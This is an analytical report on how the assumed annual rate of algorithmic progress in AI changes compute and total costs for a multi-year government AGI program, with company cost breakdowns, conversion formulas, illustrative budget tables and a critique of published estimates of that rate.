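# How the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the budget of a multi-year AGI program

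## What a training budget buys and what algorithmic progress means

An AGI program is a publicly funded, multi-year effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. If the companies that now build advanced AI are a guide, most of the money will go into computing power. The amount needed is hard to fix in advance because researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, which let a developer reach a given level of capability with less computation than it took a year earlier. This fall in required computation is called algorithmic progress, and its annual rate, *a*, is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If *a* = 3, matching a model trained today will take a third as much computation next year and a ninth as much the year after.

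Suppose two planners agree on the capability they want, the computation it would take today, the price of chips, the date, and everything else except *a*. One assumes *a* = 2 and the other *a* = 10. Over five years, the first expects the computation required to fall by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and the second by a factor of 10⁵, or 100,000. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 3,125, yet both rates lie within the range of published estimates that the research group Epoch AI has collected.

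### The parts of the budget

Chips and the data centers that hold them take the largest share of a training budget. Epoch AI used company accounts to break down and compare the costs of Anthropic, a leading American developer, and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. "R&D compute" here means computing power used to develop models rather than run them for users.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
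|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (counted under staff) | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least reliable of the three because it uses press reports of the company's projections. Anthropic has since published its own accounts ahead of a stock-market listing. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.9bn on compute and infrastructure and $1.7bn on staff in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0bn and an operating loss of $567m for the same quarter, which implies total costs of about $17.6bn. Compute and infrastructure therefore made up about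 56% of total costs, and staff about 10%.

These figures do not list power separately. A company that rents its computing pays for electricity as part of the rent. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest arrangement also works this way, with partners finding the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leasing the result. A government that builds its own site would pay for power directly and would have to commit to it early. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The planner therefore has to choose a size before learning the actual value of *a*. Buying late is possible but more expensive. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost significantly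 more than comparable multi-year ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, according to Epoch AI, including practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score. Security covers protecting the trained model and the methods behind it from theft, and vetting the people who handle them. None of the company breakdowns above lists security separately, and a state program would probably spend more on it than a company does.

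The annual rate affects some of these items much more than others. A high *a* reduces the number of chips a given model requires and the power needed to run them, but it does not directly change the cost of salaries, data contracts or guards. If anything, *a* depends on some of these items, because researchers, data and experiments produce algorithmic progress.

### How the compute divides

Developers use their computing power for final training runs, research experiments and inference. The final training run produces the model that the developer releases or uses. Research experiments come before it and include running smaller trials, generating artificial training data, testing ideas that fail, and training whole models that outsiders never see. Inference means running finished models.

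A final training run begins with pretraining, the most general stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. Post-training then shapes the model for particular tasks. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and developers reward what works. Developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

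Only a small share of an AI company's R&D compute spending pays for the final training runs that produce its released models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5bn on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to these runs. To see whether OpenAI was unusual, they looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, which had just disclosed their spending in order to list in Hong Kong. They estimated the dollar cost of the computation behind each company's published models and divided it by the disclosed total. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Much of MiniMax's higher figure comes from an uncertain estimate for one family of video models; without that family, the share drops to about 12%.

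Three companies are a small sample, and the estimate for each has wide error bars. The figures also measure spending rather than operations performed, and because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, a dollar of experiments usually yields less computation than a dollar of final runs. Still, the rough proportion has held across companies of very different sizes, so a planner who prices only the final run has priced perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the R&D compute.

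The newest evidence on how compute spending splits between developing and running models again comes from Anthropic. Most of its $8.9bn compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A public program with few outside users might spend a smaller share on serving them, though it would still need to run its models for testing and its own research.

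Suppose a program spends 60% of its budget on compute, two-thirds of that on R&D, and a tenth of the R&D compute on final runs. Strictly, *a* describes only the final runs, which take 4% of the budget. Whether experiments get cheaper as well depends on what researchers do with the savings. If they size their experiments in proportion to the final run, the whole R&D compute bill falls with the cost of that run. If they use the freed chips to run more experiments, the bill may not fall at all. OpenAI's record seems closer to the second case. GPT-5's final run took less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the total computation used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5bn in 2024 to a projected $9bn in 2025.

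### From operations to dollars

The unit for counting computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. (The similar-looking "FLOP per second" measures the speed of a chip.) To turn a total into money, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For the H800, an Nvidia chip, they put the peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assume a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining and less in reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

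The formula converts the two planners' disagreement into dollars. Suppose the capability they want would take 10²⁹ FLOP today, a figure invented for illustration. After five years, the first planner expects to need about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the second 10²⁴. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, with prices held constant, the first planner's final run costs about $7bn and the second's about $2.2m. Across the full assumed ranges of utilization and hourly price, the highest estimate for either run is less than five times the lowest, so uncertainty about the price of computing is small compared with uncertainty about the annual rate of algorithmic progress.

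### Algorithmic progress as a shift of a curve

Algorithmic progress can be shown on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, in powers of ten, and capability on the vertical axis. With a fixed set of methods, more compute gives more capability, so the line rises to the right. A better method, such as a way of filtering bad text out of the training data, lets developers reach each level of capability with less compute, so the line moves to the left. Epoch AI defines progress by this shift and calls its size, expressed as a factor, the compute efficiency gain. Some authors prefer the name "software progress", since better data may account for more of the shift than better algorithms do.

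The graph shows how much less compute is needed for the same capability (reading horizontally) and how much more capability the same compute produces (reading vertically). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A developer using 2020 methods would have needed a much larger training run to get that score.

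Effective compute expresses the size of that hypothetical larger run. It is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. If the annual rate stays constant, the gain after *t* years is *a*ᵗ, so

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed in the base year ÷ *a*ᵗ

effective compute after *t* years = physical compute × *a*ᵗ

If *a* = 3, for instance, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP three years after the base year counts as 27 times that amount, or 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. The program reaches its target when effective compute equals the compute the target would have required in the base year.

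The simple picture assumes that a method saves the same factor at every scale, which makes the new line parallel to the old one. But some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save more in large runs than in small ones. These make the line steeper, so no single value of *a* is right for every size of run. The definition also counts only training compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now also raise performance by letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A program can therefore buy some capability with running costs instead of training costs, and a rate defined on training compute does not include that expense.

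### Converting between units

Authors state the same rate in different ways. Some give the halving time, the time in which the compute requirement halves. Others give orders of magnitude per year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. The conversions are

halving time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *a*

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *a*

| Annual rate | Halving time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years for a tenfold fall |
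|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 1.0 |

A halving time of 8 months, to take a common round figure, equals about 2.8x a year.

Rates of algorithmic progress are better stated in orders of magnitude than in percentages. A requirement that falls 67% a year sounds close to one that falls 90% a year, but the first is a 3x annual reduction and the second is 10x. Orders of magnitude can also be added across years. The two planners' assumptions differ by 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, or 3.5 over five years, which is the earlier factor of roughly 3,000.

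Hardware price-performance, *h*, is the yearly factor by which a dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.49x a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, after adjusting for inflation. Price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Better hardware lowers the price of a FLOP, whereas algorithmic progress lowers the number of FLOP a capability takes. For a fixed capability the two factors multiply, so at *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.49 the cost of the final run would fall about 4.5-fold in a year.

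### Three goals a program may have

What the annual rate does to the budget depends on what the program is for.

If a program aims at a fixed capability, such as a system that can do a specified range of work at human level, a high rate of algorithmic progress only helps. The government can either spend less or reach the target sooner. Suppose the largest training run the program can afford falls short of the target by a factor of 1,000. If physical compute stays the same, the program reaches the target after about ten years at *a* = 2 and after three at *a* = 10.

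The program may instead commit to releasing a more capable model every year. Algorithmic progress then provides part of each year's increase in effective compute, and additional chips must provide the rest. If the schedule requires effective compute to rise tenfold a year (again only an illustration), a program with *a* = 2 must expand its physical compute fivefold every year. At *a* = 10 it can keep the machines it has. An error in the assumed rate compounds, so the harm it does grows from little in the first year to a great deal by the last.

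A government may instead want parity with the leading developer, meaning models about as good as the best anywhere. The rate then largely cancels out, because the leader benefits from it too. If both have the same methods, the program needs as much physical compute as the leader, whatever *a* is. Matching that compute is expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5x a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3bn in the first half of 2025 to $8.9bn a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI has committed to about $50bn of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate. A high rate can even make parity more expensive. If the program learns of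 each new method six months after the leader does, it needs extra chips to make up for half a year of algorithmic progress, bringing its total to 1.4 times the leader's compute at *a* = 2 and 3.2 times at *a* = 10.

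## How an annual rate compounds over a five- or ten-year budget

A program that aims at a fixed capability needs to know what the computing will cost in the year it buys it. If the annual rate of algorithmic progress, *a*, and hardware price-performance, *h*, both stay constant, then

cost after *t* years = cost today ÷ (*a* × *h*)ᵗ

where "cost today" is what the training run would cost with present methods at present prices.

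The two rates multiply because they act one after the other. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a chain of two functions, the first converting dollars into operations and the second converting operations into the performance of the trained model. After *t* years, a dollar buys *h*ᵗ times as many operations, and each operation does the work of *a*ᵗ operations today. A dollar then buys the same performance as *a*ᵗ × *h*ᵗ dollars today, so the price of a fixed level of performance falls by that factor. Epoch AI built its interactive model of AI timelines the same way.

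Pilz and colleagues also report figures that allow a rough check. Every nine months, better algorithms halved the compute required for programs that classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Over four years, the first trend should cut the cost by a factor of 40 and the second by a factor of 4, or 160 together. The actual cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. This is close to 160, given that the two trends were measured over longer periods.

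Taking logarithms shows how an error in *a* affects the result:

log cost = log cost today − *t* × (log *a* + log *h*)

Over *t* years, algorithmic progress divides the cost of a run by *a*^*t*, so a small percentage error in *a* becomes about *t* times that percentage in the cost. If the true rate is 3.03 instead of the assumed 3, an error of 1%, the run costs 4.9% less than planned after five years and 9.5% less after ten. Larger errors grow much faster than this rule suggests. A 10% error in *a* changes the cost by a factor of 1.6 over five years and 2.6 over ten. If *a* is wrong by a factor of 2, the cost is wrong by a factor of 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten.

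### What to assume about chip prices

An error in *h* compounds in the same way, but *h* is much better known. The examples below use *h* = 1.3, from Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025). They estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if it spent the same share of its economy on AI as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo program, about $244bn a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also uses 1.3, taken from Epoch AI's 2024 data. In an older study of graphics chips, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the chips AI researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the top chips, or 1.40x and 1.26x a year.

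The newest data show faster improvement. Epoch AI estimates 1.49, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66, so 1.3 falls just below the range. It divided the total computing performance sold each quarter by what buyers paid, using the 24 types of AI chip for which it had both sales and prices. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, fits a 30% annual fall in the price of a unit of chip performance, equivalent to *h* = 1.43. Dividing Epoch AI's growth rate for training compute by its growth rate for training cost also gives about 1.43. All three figures draw on Epoch AI's databases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

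A public buyer has reasons to plan on a figure below 1.49. Epoch AI bases its figure on the peak speeds in chip makers' specification sheets and the price of the chip without its server. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, a price an outside customer would be unlikely to get.

Prices can also rise for a while. One-year rental contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that server makers have warned Nvidia's biggest customers that prices will rise from early 2027, in many cases by more than 15%, because memory is scarce. A budget in current dollars should also use 1.45, Epoch AI's figure before adjusting for inflation, instead of 1.49.

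Raising *h* from 1.3 to 1.49 halves the cost after five years. If chips stopped getting cheaper, that cost would be 3.7 times what it is at *h* = 1.3. The published estimates of *a* produce differences thousands of times larger.

### A fixed capability

The three examples that follow are illustrations of the arithmetic, and their starting sums are invented.

In the first, a government wants a capability whose training run would need $1 trillion of hardware today. Epoch AI reports that global capital spending on AI is approaching that amount per year. The sum is also nearly twice what Anthropic has committed to spend on future computing, which Forlini puts at $542bn to $567bn. At the price-performance and utilization that Berg and Ho assumed for the H100, $1 trillion of hardware would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, or roughly 7,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's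 leading model of 2023. The machines would still be useful after the run. If they lose value evenly over four years, as Berg and Ho assume, the run uses up about 7% of their purchase price. The formula applies to both the purchase price and the cost of using the machines for 100 days.

| Annual rate (*a*) | Hardware cost after five years | Hardware cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | $35.5bn | $1.3bn |
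| 2x | $8.4bn | $71m |
| 3x | $1.1bn | $1.2m |
| 10x | $2.7m | $7 |

*Illustration: $1 trillion today, h = 1.3.*

After five years the highest cost is about 13,000 times the lowest, or (10 ÷ 1.5)⁵. The choice of *h* doesn't affect this ratio, because every row contains the same *h* and it cancels. At 1.5x the project remains a major national commitment, and at 10x a university department could pay for it out of a research grant.

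The $7 in the last row is absurd, and nobody should plan on it. Ten years at 10x a year divides the compute requirement by ten billion, which leaves about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 could do that in less than a day. It is also about a millionth of the compute GPT-4 took, for a model that was supposed to need 7,000 times as much as GPT-4.

The historical record supports the same conclusion. Willison (2026) reproduces figures from nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models cheaply. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5x a year. This rate already includes cheaper hardware, and it is close to the *a* = 2 row of the table, where *a* × *h* is 2.6. If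 algorithmic progress had run at 10x a year over the same period, with *h* = 1.3, training a GPT-2 would now cost less than a tenth of a cent. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and some innovations save more in large runs than in small ones, so its record may understate the gain for the largest models, but the understatement would have to be enormous for the $7 figure to be realistic.

Epoch AI, whose newsletter gives 10x a year as a best guess for the current rate, raises a similar difficulty. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should have been about a million times more efficient. That seems far too much given how similar their algorithms are.

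A rate of 10x a year could still be right for the next year or two, but it is a mistake to raise a rate measured over a short period to the tenth power. If the rate varies, the planner has to multiply the yearly rates together, and a few slow years in the second half of a program are enough to change the ten-year column by orders of magnitude. The $1.2m figure at 3x is suspect for the same reason, even though it looks more plausible.

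### A schedule of rising capability

The second program has promised a more capable model every year, and its schedule requires effective compute to grow tenfold annually. It spends $10bn on computing in the first year, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Algorithmic progress supplies a factor of *a* each year and cheaper hardware a factor of *h*. Money has to supply the rest, so spending grows by 10 ÷ (*a* × *h*) a year. Calling that growth factor *g*, the total for five years is

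$10bn × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴)

| Annual rate (*a*) | Yearly change in spending (*g*) | Spending in year five | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.1x | $6.9 trillion | $8.6 trillion |
| 2x | 3.8x | $2.2 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| 3x | 2.6x | $432bn | $700bn |
| 10x | 0.77x | $3.5bn | $32bn |

*Illustration: $10bn in year one, effective compute growing tenfold a year, h = 1.3.*

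The totals differ by a factor of about 270, much less than the 13,000 in the first example, because the first year costs the same at any rate and only four years of difference have built up by the fifth.

The 2x row is close to what the leading companies have been doing. It requires physical compute to grow 5x a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training runs since 2020, and spending to grow 3.8x a year, compared with an estimated 3.5x for training costs. Total compute spending is growing about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But no company has kept this up for five years from a starting point of $10bn. The 1.5x row requires $6.9 trillion in year five, which is more than a fifth of the American economy, using the size implied by Berg and Ho's figures. NASA received 0.8% of the economy at its peak. A government would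 drop the schedule long before spending reached $6.9 trillion a year.

Spending stays level when *a* × *h* equals 10, which at *h* = 1.3 means *a* = 7.7. Annual spending rises each year if *a* is below that rate and falls if it is above. The table's figures also assume that the program rents its computing and pays for all of it again each year. A program that owned its chips could reuse them, and at *a* = 10 it could buy its machines once and spend little on hardware after that.

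If the planner budgets for algorithmic progress of 3x a year and the true rate is 2x, the second year costs $38bn instead of $26bn, which is 50% over, and the fifth year costs about five times its budget. At low rates, most of the spending also falls in the last year, which takes 74% of the five-year total at 2x and 81% at 1.5x. A finance ministry that approves the program based on its first two years has therefore seen only a small part of the total cost.

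### A fixed sum of money

The third program has $50bn to spend on hardware and wants the capability from the first example. It cannot change the sum, so it waits until the price has fallen far enough. The price has to drop from $1 trillion to $50bn, a factor of 20. Setting (*a* × *h*)ᵗ equal to 20 and solving for *t* gives

years until affordable = ln 20 ÷ ln(*a* × *h*)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

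| Annual rate (*a*) | Years until $50bn is enough | Time saved by doubling the sum | Extra delay if the run would really cost $10 trillion today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 4.5 | 12 months | 3.4 years |
| 2x | 3.1 | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| 3x | 2.2 | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 10x | 1.2 | 3 months | 0.9 years |

*Illustration: $1 trillion today, h = 1.3.*

The latest date is about four times as far off as the earliest, while in the first example the same four rates gave costs that differed 13,000-fold. Cost depends on *a* raised to the power of *t*, so the gap in cost between two values of *a* grows exponentially with time. The date depends only on the logarithm of *a* × *h*, and logarithms change slowly. For example, 13 is almost seven times 1.95, but its logarithm is less than four times as large. At *a* = 3, a 1% error in the rate changes the cost in year five by about 5% and the date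 in the table by six days.

This is a good reason to ask "When could we afford it?" before asking "What will it cost in 2031?" A planner who believes *a* is between 1.5 and 10 can say almost nothing useful about the cost in 2031, but can say that the run will be affordable in one to five years if $1 trillion is the right starting figure. That figure could easily be too low, because nobody has built such a system. The last column of the table shows how much later the date falls if the capability needs ten times as much compute as the planner thought. The delay is less than a year at *a* = 10 but almost three and a half years at *a* = 1.5, where a five-year program ends before it can afford the run.

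The ratio between the waits at two rates of progress is the same for any target, but the difference in years grows as the target gets harder. For a run that costs 1,000 times the available money, the wait is 10.3 years at 1.5x a year and 2.7 years at 10x. A ten-year program would narrowly miss the target at 1.5x and reach it about seven years early at 10x.

Doubling the budget has little effect when progress is fast. An extra $50bn brings the date forward by a year at 1.5x and by three months at 10x. A high rate therefore gives a government with a fixed target and no rival a reason to wait. Construction time limits the benefit of a high rate, though. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so at 10x the budget would be enough to reach the target before a site ordered today could open.

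Waiting also has a smaller downside than it seems to, because the same sum buys a better model each year, even before it is enough to reach the target. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and the falling price of a given level of performance the access effect. A program that aims for parity with the leader gains nothing by waiting, since the leader benefits from the same progress.

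### Costs that do not fall with algorithms

So far the examples have counted only computing, and better algorithms leave a program's other costs unchanged. If compute is a share *c* of the budget and its cost falls by a factor *F*, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

(1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ *F*

As *F* becomes very large, the second term disappears and 1 − *c* remains. Efficiency can therefore save at most *c*, however fast algorithms improve. (Computer engineers know the same relationship as Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster.)

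The size of *c* depends on which computing gets cheaper. In the illustrative program used earlier, compute is 60% of the budget, R&D compute 40% and final training runs 4%. The table shows the program's total cost for the same work after five years, as a share of the original budget.

| What gets cheaper | *c* | Total at *a* = 1.5 | Total at *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 4% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
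| All R&D compute | 40% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| All compute | 60% | 42.1% | 40.0% |

*Illustration: h = 1.3, all other costs constant.*

The 13,000-fold disagreement makes almost no difference to the total budget after five years. Even at 1.5x, the cost of computing falls by a factor of 28 in that time, so reducing it further saves very little. The gap between the totals is larger early on. After one year, with all compute getting cheaper, the total is 71% of the original budget at 1.5x and 45% at 10x. After five years, the choice of row matters much more than the rate, and that choice depends on whether the program uses better algorithms to spend less on experiments or to run more of them.

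Real values of *c* are uncertain as well. At the three companies in Epoch AI's breakdown, all compute made up 57% to 70% of costs, so a program with similar proportions could save at most that share. The share for final runs is less certain. For MiniMax without its video models, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5% of R&D compute, which would put *c* between about 3% and 9% in the illustrative program.

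The costs within "all compute" also fall at different rates. Berg and Ho take hardware to be about 80% of the cost of owning a computing cluster. The rest, which includes electricity, shrinks when the program needs fewer chips but does not follow *h*. The cost of running finished models follows a separate trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by 5x to 10x a year. That is the price customers pay to use a model, and its fall already reflects better hardware and market forces such as competition. Using this figure as *a* in the formula would count the hardware gains twice and apply a price for using models to the cost of training them.

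Costs other than computing limit how far the budget can fall when computing gets cheaper, but not how far it can rise when computing gets more expensive. Suppose the program with the yearly schedule also spends a constant $6.7bn a year on everything else, so that compute is 60% of its first-year budget. At *a* = 10, adding these costs raises the five-year total from $32bn to $65bn, and more than half of that goes to things that algorithms do not affect. At *a* = 1.5, the total is still $8.6 trillion, and computing takes 99.9% of the budget by year five.

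## Estimating the rate from released models

A developer could measure *a* directly by training one large model with this year's methods and another with last year's, but few would pay for a large model that is worse than it needs to be. Researchers therefore infer the rate from models that companies have already released. For each model, they need its training compute, a measure of its capability, and its release date. They use two methods to get a rate from this data, and each has produced estimates from about 2x a year to 10x or more.

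### Tracking the least compute for a fixed capability

The simpler method fixes a level of capability, such as a score on a test, and tracks how many FLOP are needed to reach it. The researcher lists the models that reach the level in order of release and keeps those that took less compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date. The points form a falling line, and its slope gives the rate. Suppose the first model to reach some score took 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later another developer matches it with 10²⁴. The requirement fell tenfold in two years, so *a* is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

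Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used this method in 2020 on programs that classify photographs. They rebuilt popular open-source programs, measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the best such program of 2012, and found that the requirement had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives their result as a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 translation program matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, or nearly 4x a year. The 2017 program was a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

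The estimated rate depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Early methods could have reached an easy level with somewhat more compute, so the improvement in methods looks small. For a hard level, they might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress. According to Epoch AI, changing the test and score can change the estimated rate by a factor of about ten.

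The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Across models released between late 2022 and early 2025, this requirement fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they added smaller developers. The method uses only the model that needed the least compute, and out of several hundred models, that one is likely to be atypical.

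A trend line fitted to only a few models can be far too steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold reduction in compute every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year. That figure is clearly implausible, but the same kind of accident can make a true rate of 3x a year look like 10x, and that error is much harder to notice because 10x is believable.

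Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it from hints, which adds another source of error. If the estimate for the second model in the invented example is a third of the true figure, the true saving over two years is only 3.3-fold, and *a* is 1.8 instead of 3.2.

### Fitting an equation to many models

The second method uses all the models with known compute, including those that set no record. The researcher assumes that capability depends on compute and date in some simple way, then finds the coefficients that fit the data best. The plainest version is

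capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b* × years + a constant

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is what a year of better methods adds when compute stays the same. For capability to stay level as the years pass, ln(compute) has to fall by *b* ÷ *k* a year, and therefore

*a* = e^(*b* ÷ *k*)

Errors in *k* have a large effect on *a* because *k* is in an exponent. With *b* at an illustrative 0.3, halving *k* from 0.2 to 0.1 raises *a* from 4.5 to 20.

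Measuring *k* is hard because developers have used more compute almost every year while also improving their methods. Larger training runs in the data therefore tend to have later release dates, and fitting the equation can attribute much the same improvement to either compute or better methods. Small recent models and large old ones would help to separate the two, but nobody trained very large models in the early years.

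The method also depends on the form of the equation. The version above assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, that they reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. The last assumption has turned out to be the most damaging to the estimates.

### The 2024 estimate and its intervals

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 400 language models, most of them from about 200 published papers, and had enough information to use 231, released between 2012 and 2023. They measured capability by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. All the scores came from three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. These had been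 in use for many years, so old and new models had comparable scores.

Their equation starts from a known relationship between loss, the size of a model and the amount of training data:

loss = *A* ÷ (effective parameters)^α + *B* ÷ (effective data)^β

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. An "effective" quantity is the actual quantity multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of data, so reducing either one reduces compute by the same factor, and the two reductions multiply.

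The team tried about 90 versions of this equation. They scored each version by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest, then chose one that did about as well as the best but had fewer coefficients. In that version, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 each year.

Even 231 models are not many for estimating this rate. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis without transformers, which left about half the data, the central estimate of the halving time was still close, at 8.8 months. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time would mean that methods had got worse. They also noted that their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, while no pair of models in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

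Three different intervals for this study are in circulation:

- The first version, which the team posted in March 2024, has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI's summary rounds it to 5 to 14 months. In yearly terms it is 1.8x to 6.3x, which matches the 2x to 6x that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives.
- The version that Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has an interval of about 2 to 22 months.
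- Epoch AI's newsletter gives 1.5x to 64x a year, after a recalculation with updated data.

The first interval covers error in the coefficients of one preferred equation, assuming the equation itself is right. The conference interval pools results from more than a dozen forms of the equation, so it also reflects uncertainty about which form to use. A similar calculation in the first version, using its ten best equations, gave 1.5 to 17.6 months, but that version's summary reported the narrower range. The data also changed between versions, and the preferred equation's estimate fell from 8.4 months to 6.1, or 3.9x a year. Epoch AI adds that the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, which made little difference to the numbers.

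The newsletter and the conference paper give the same interval in different units. A halving every 22 months is 1.5x a year, and a halving every 2 months is 64x (2⁶). The conference paper's unrounded lower figure is 1.7 months, or 133x a year, so rounding it to 2 months cuts the top of the range roughly in half. Ho and colleagues say they are skeptical of such fast rates. They label the interval as 90% in the summary but 95% in the text.

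The slow end matters most to a program that fears overspending, and it changed little, from 1.8x to 1.5x a year, while the fast end rose tenfold. The conference version also includes a check by the first method, based on models that matched two earlier ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi. It gives halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or 2.0x and 1.7x a year. Both rates are slower than the main estimate, though each rests on only a few models.

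### When some developers have better methods

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identified a more serious problem than the bug. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. But some developers are ahead of others, and each decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work in small trials.

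Differences in developers' methods can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also run the largest trainings, the equation attributes some of the benefit of their methods to scale, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If a developer with better methods can take the lead without a very large run, and so doesn't do one, the equation underestimates the effect of scale and overestimates the rate of progress.

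Whitfill found a hint that the second error dominates. The exponent β measures how quickly loss falls as training data increases. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so using the larger value would reduce the estimate to about one ninth.

"Nine times slower" refers to the logarithmic growth rate, so 2.8 should not be divided by 9. The compute requirement would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and *a* would drop from 2.8 to 1.12. Over five years, it would fall 1.8-fold instead of 181-fold, and a budget that relied on the faster figure would be short by a factor of 100.

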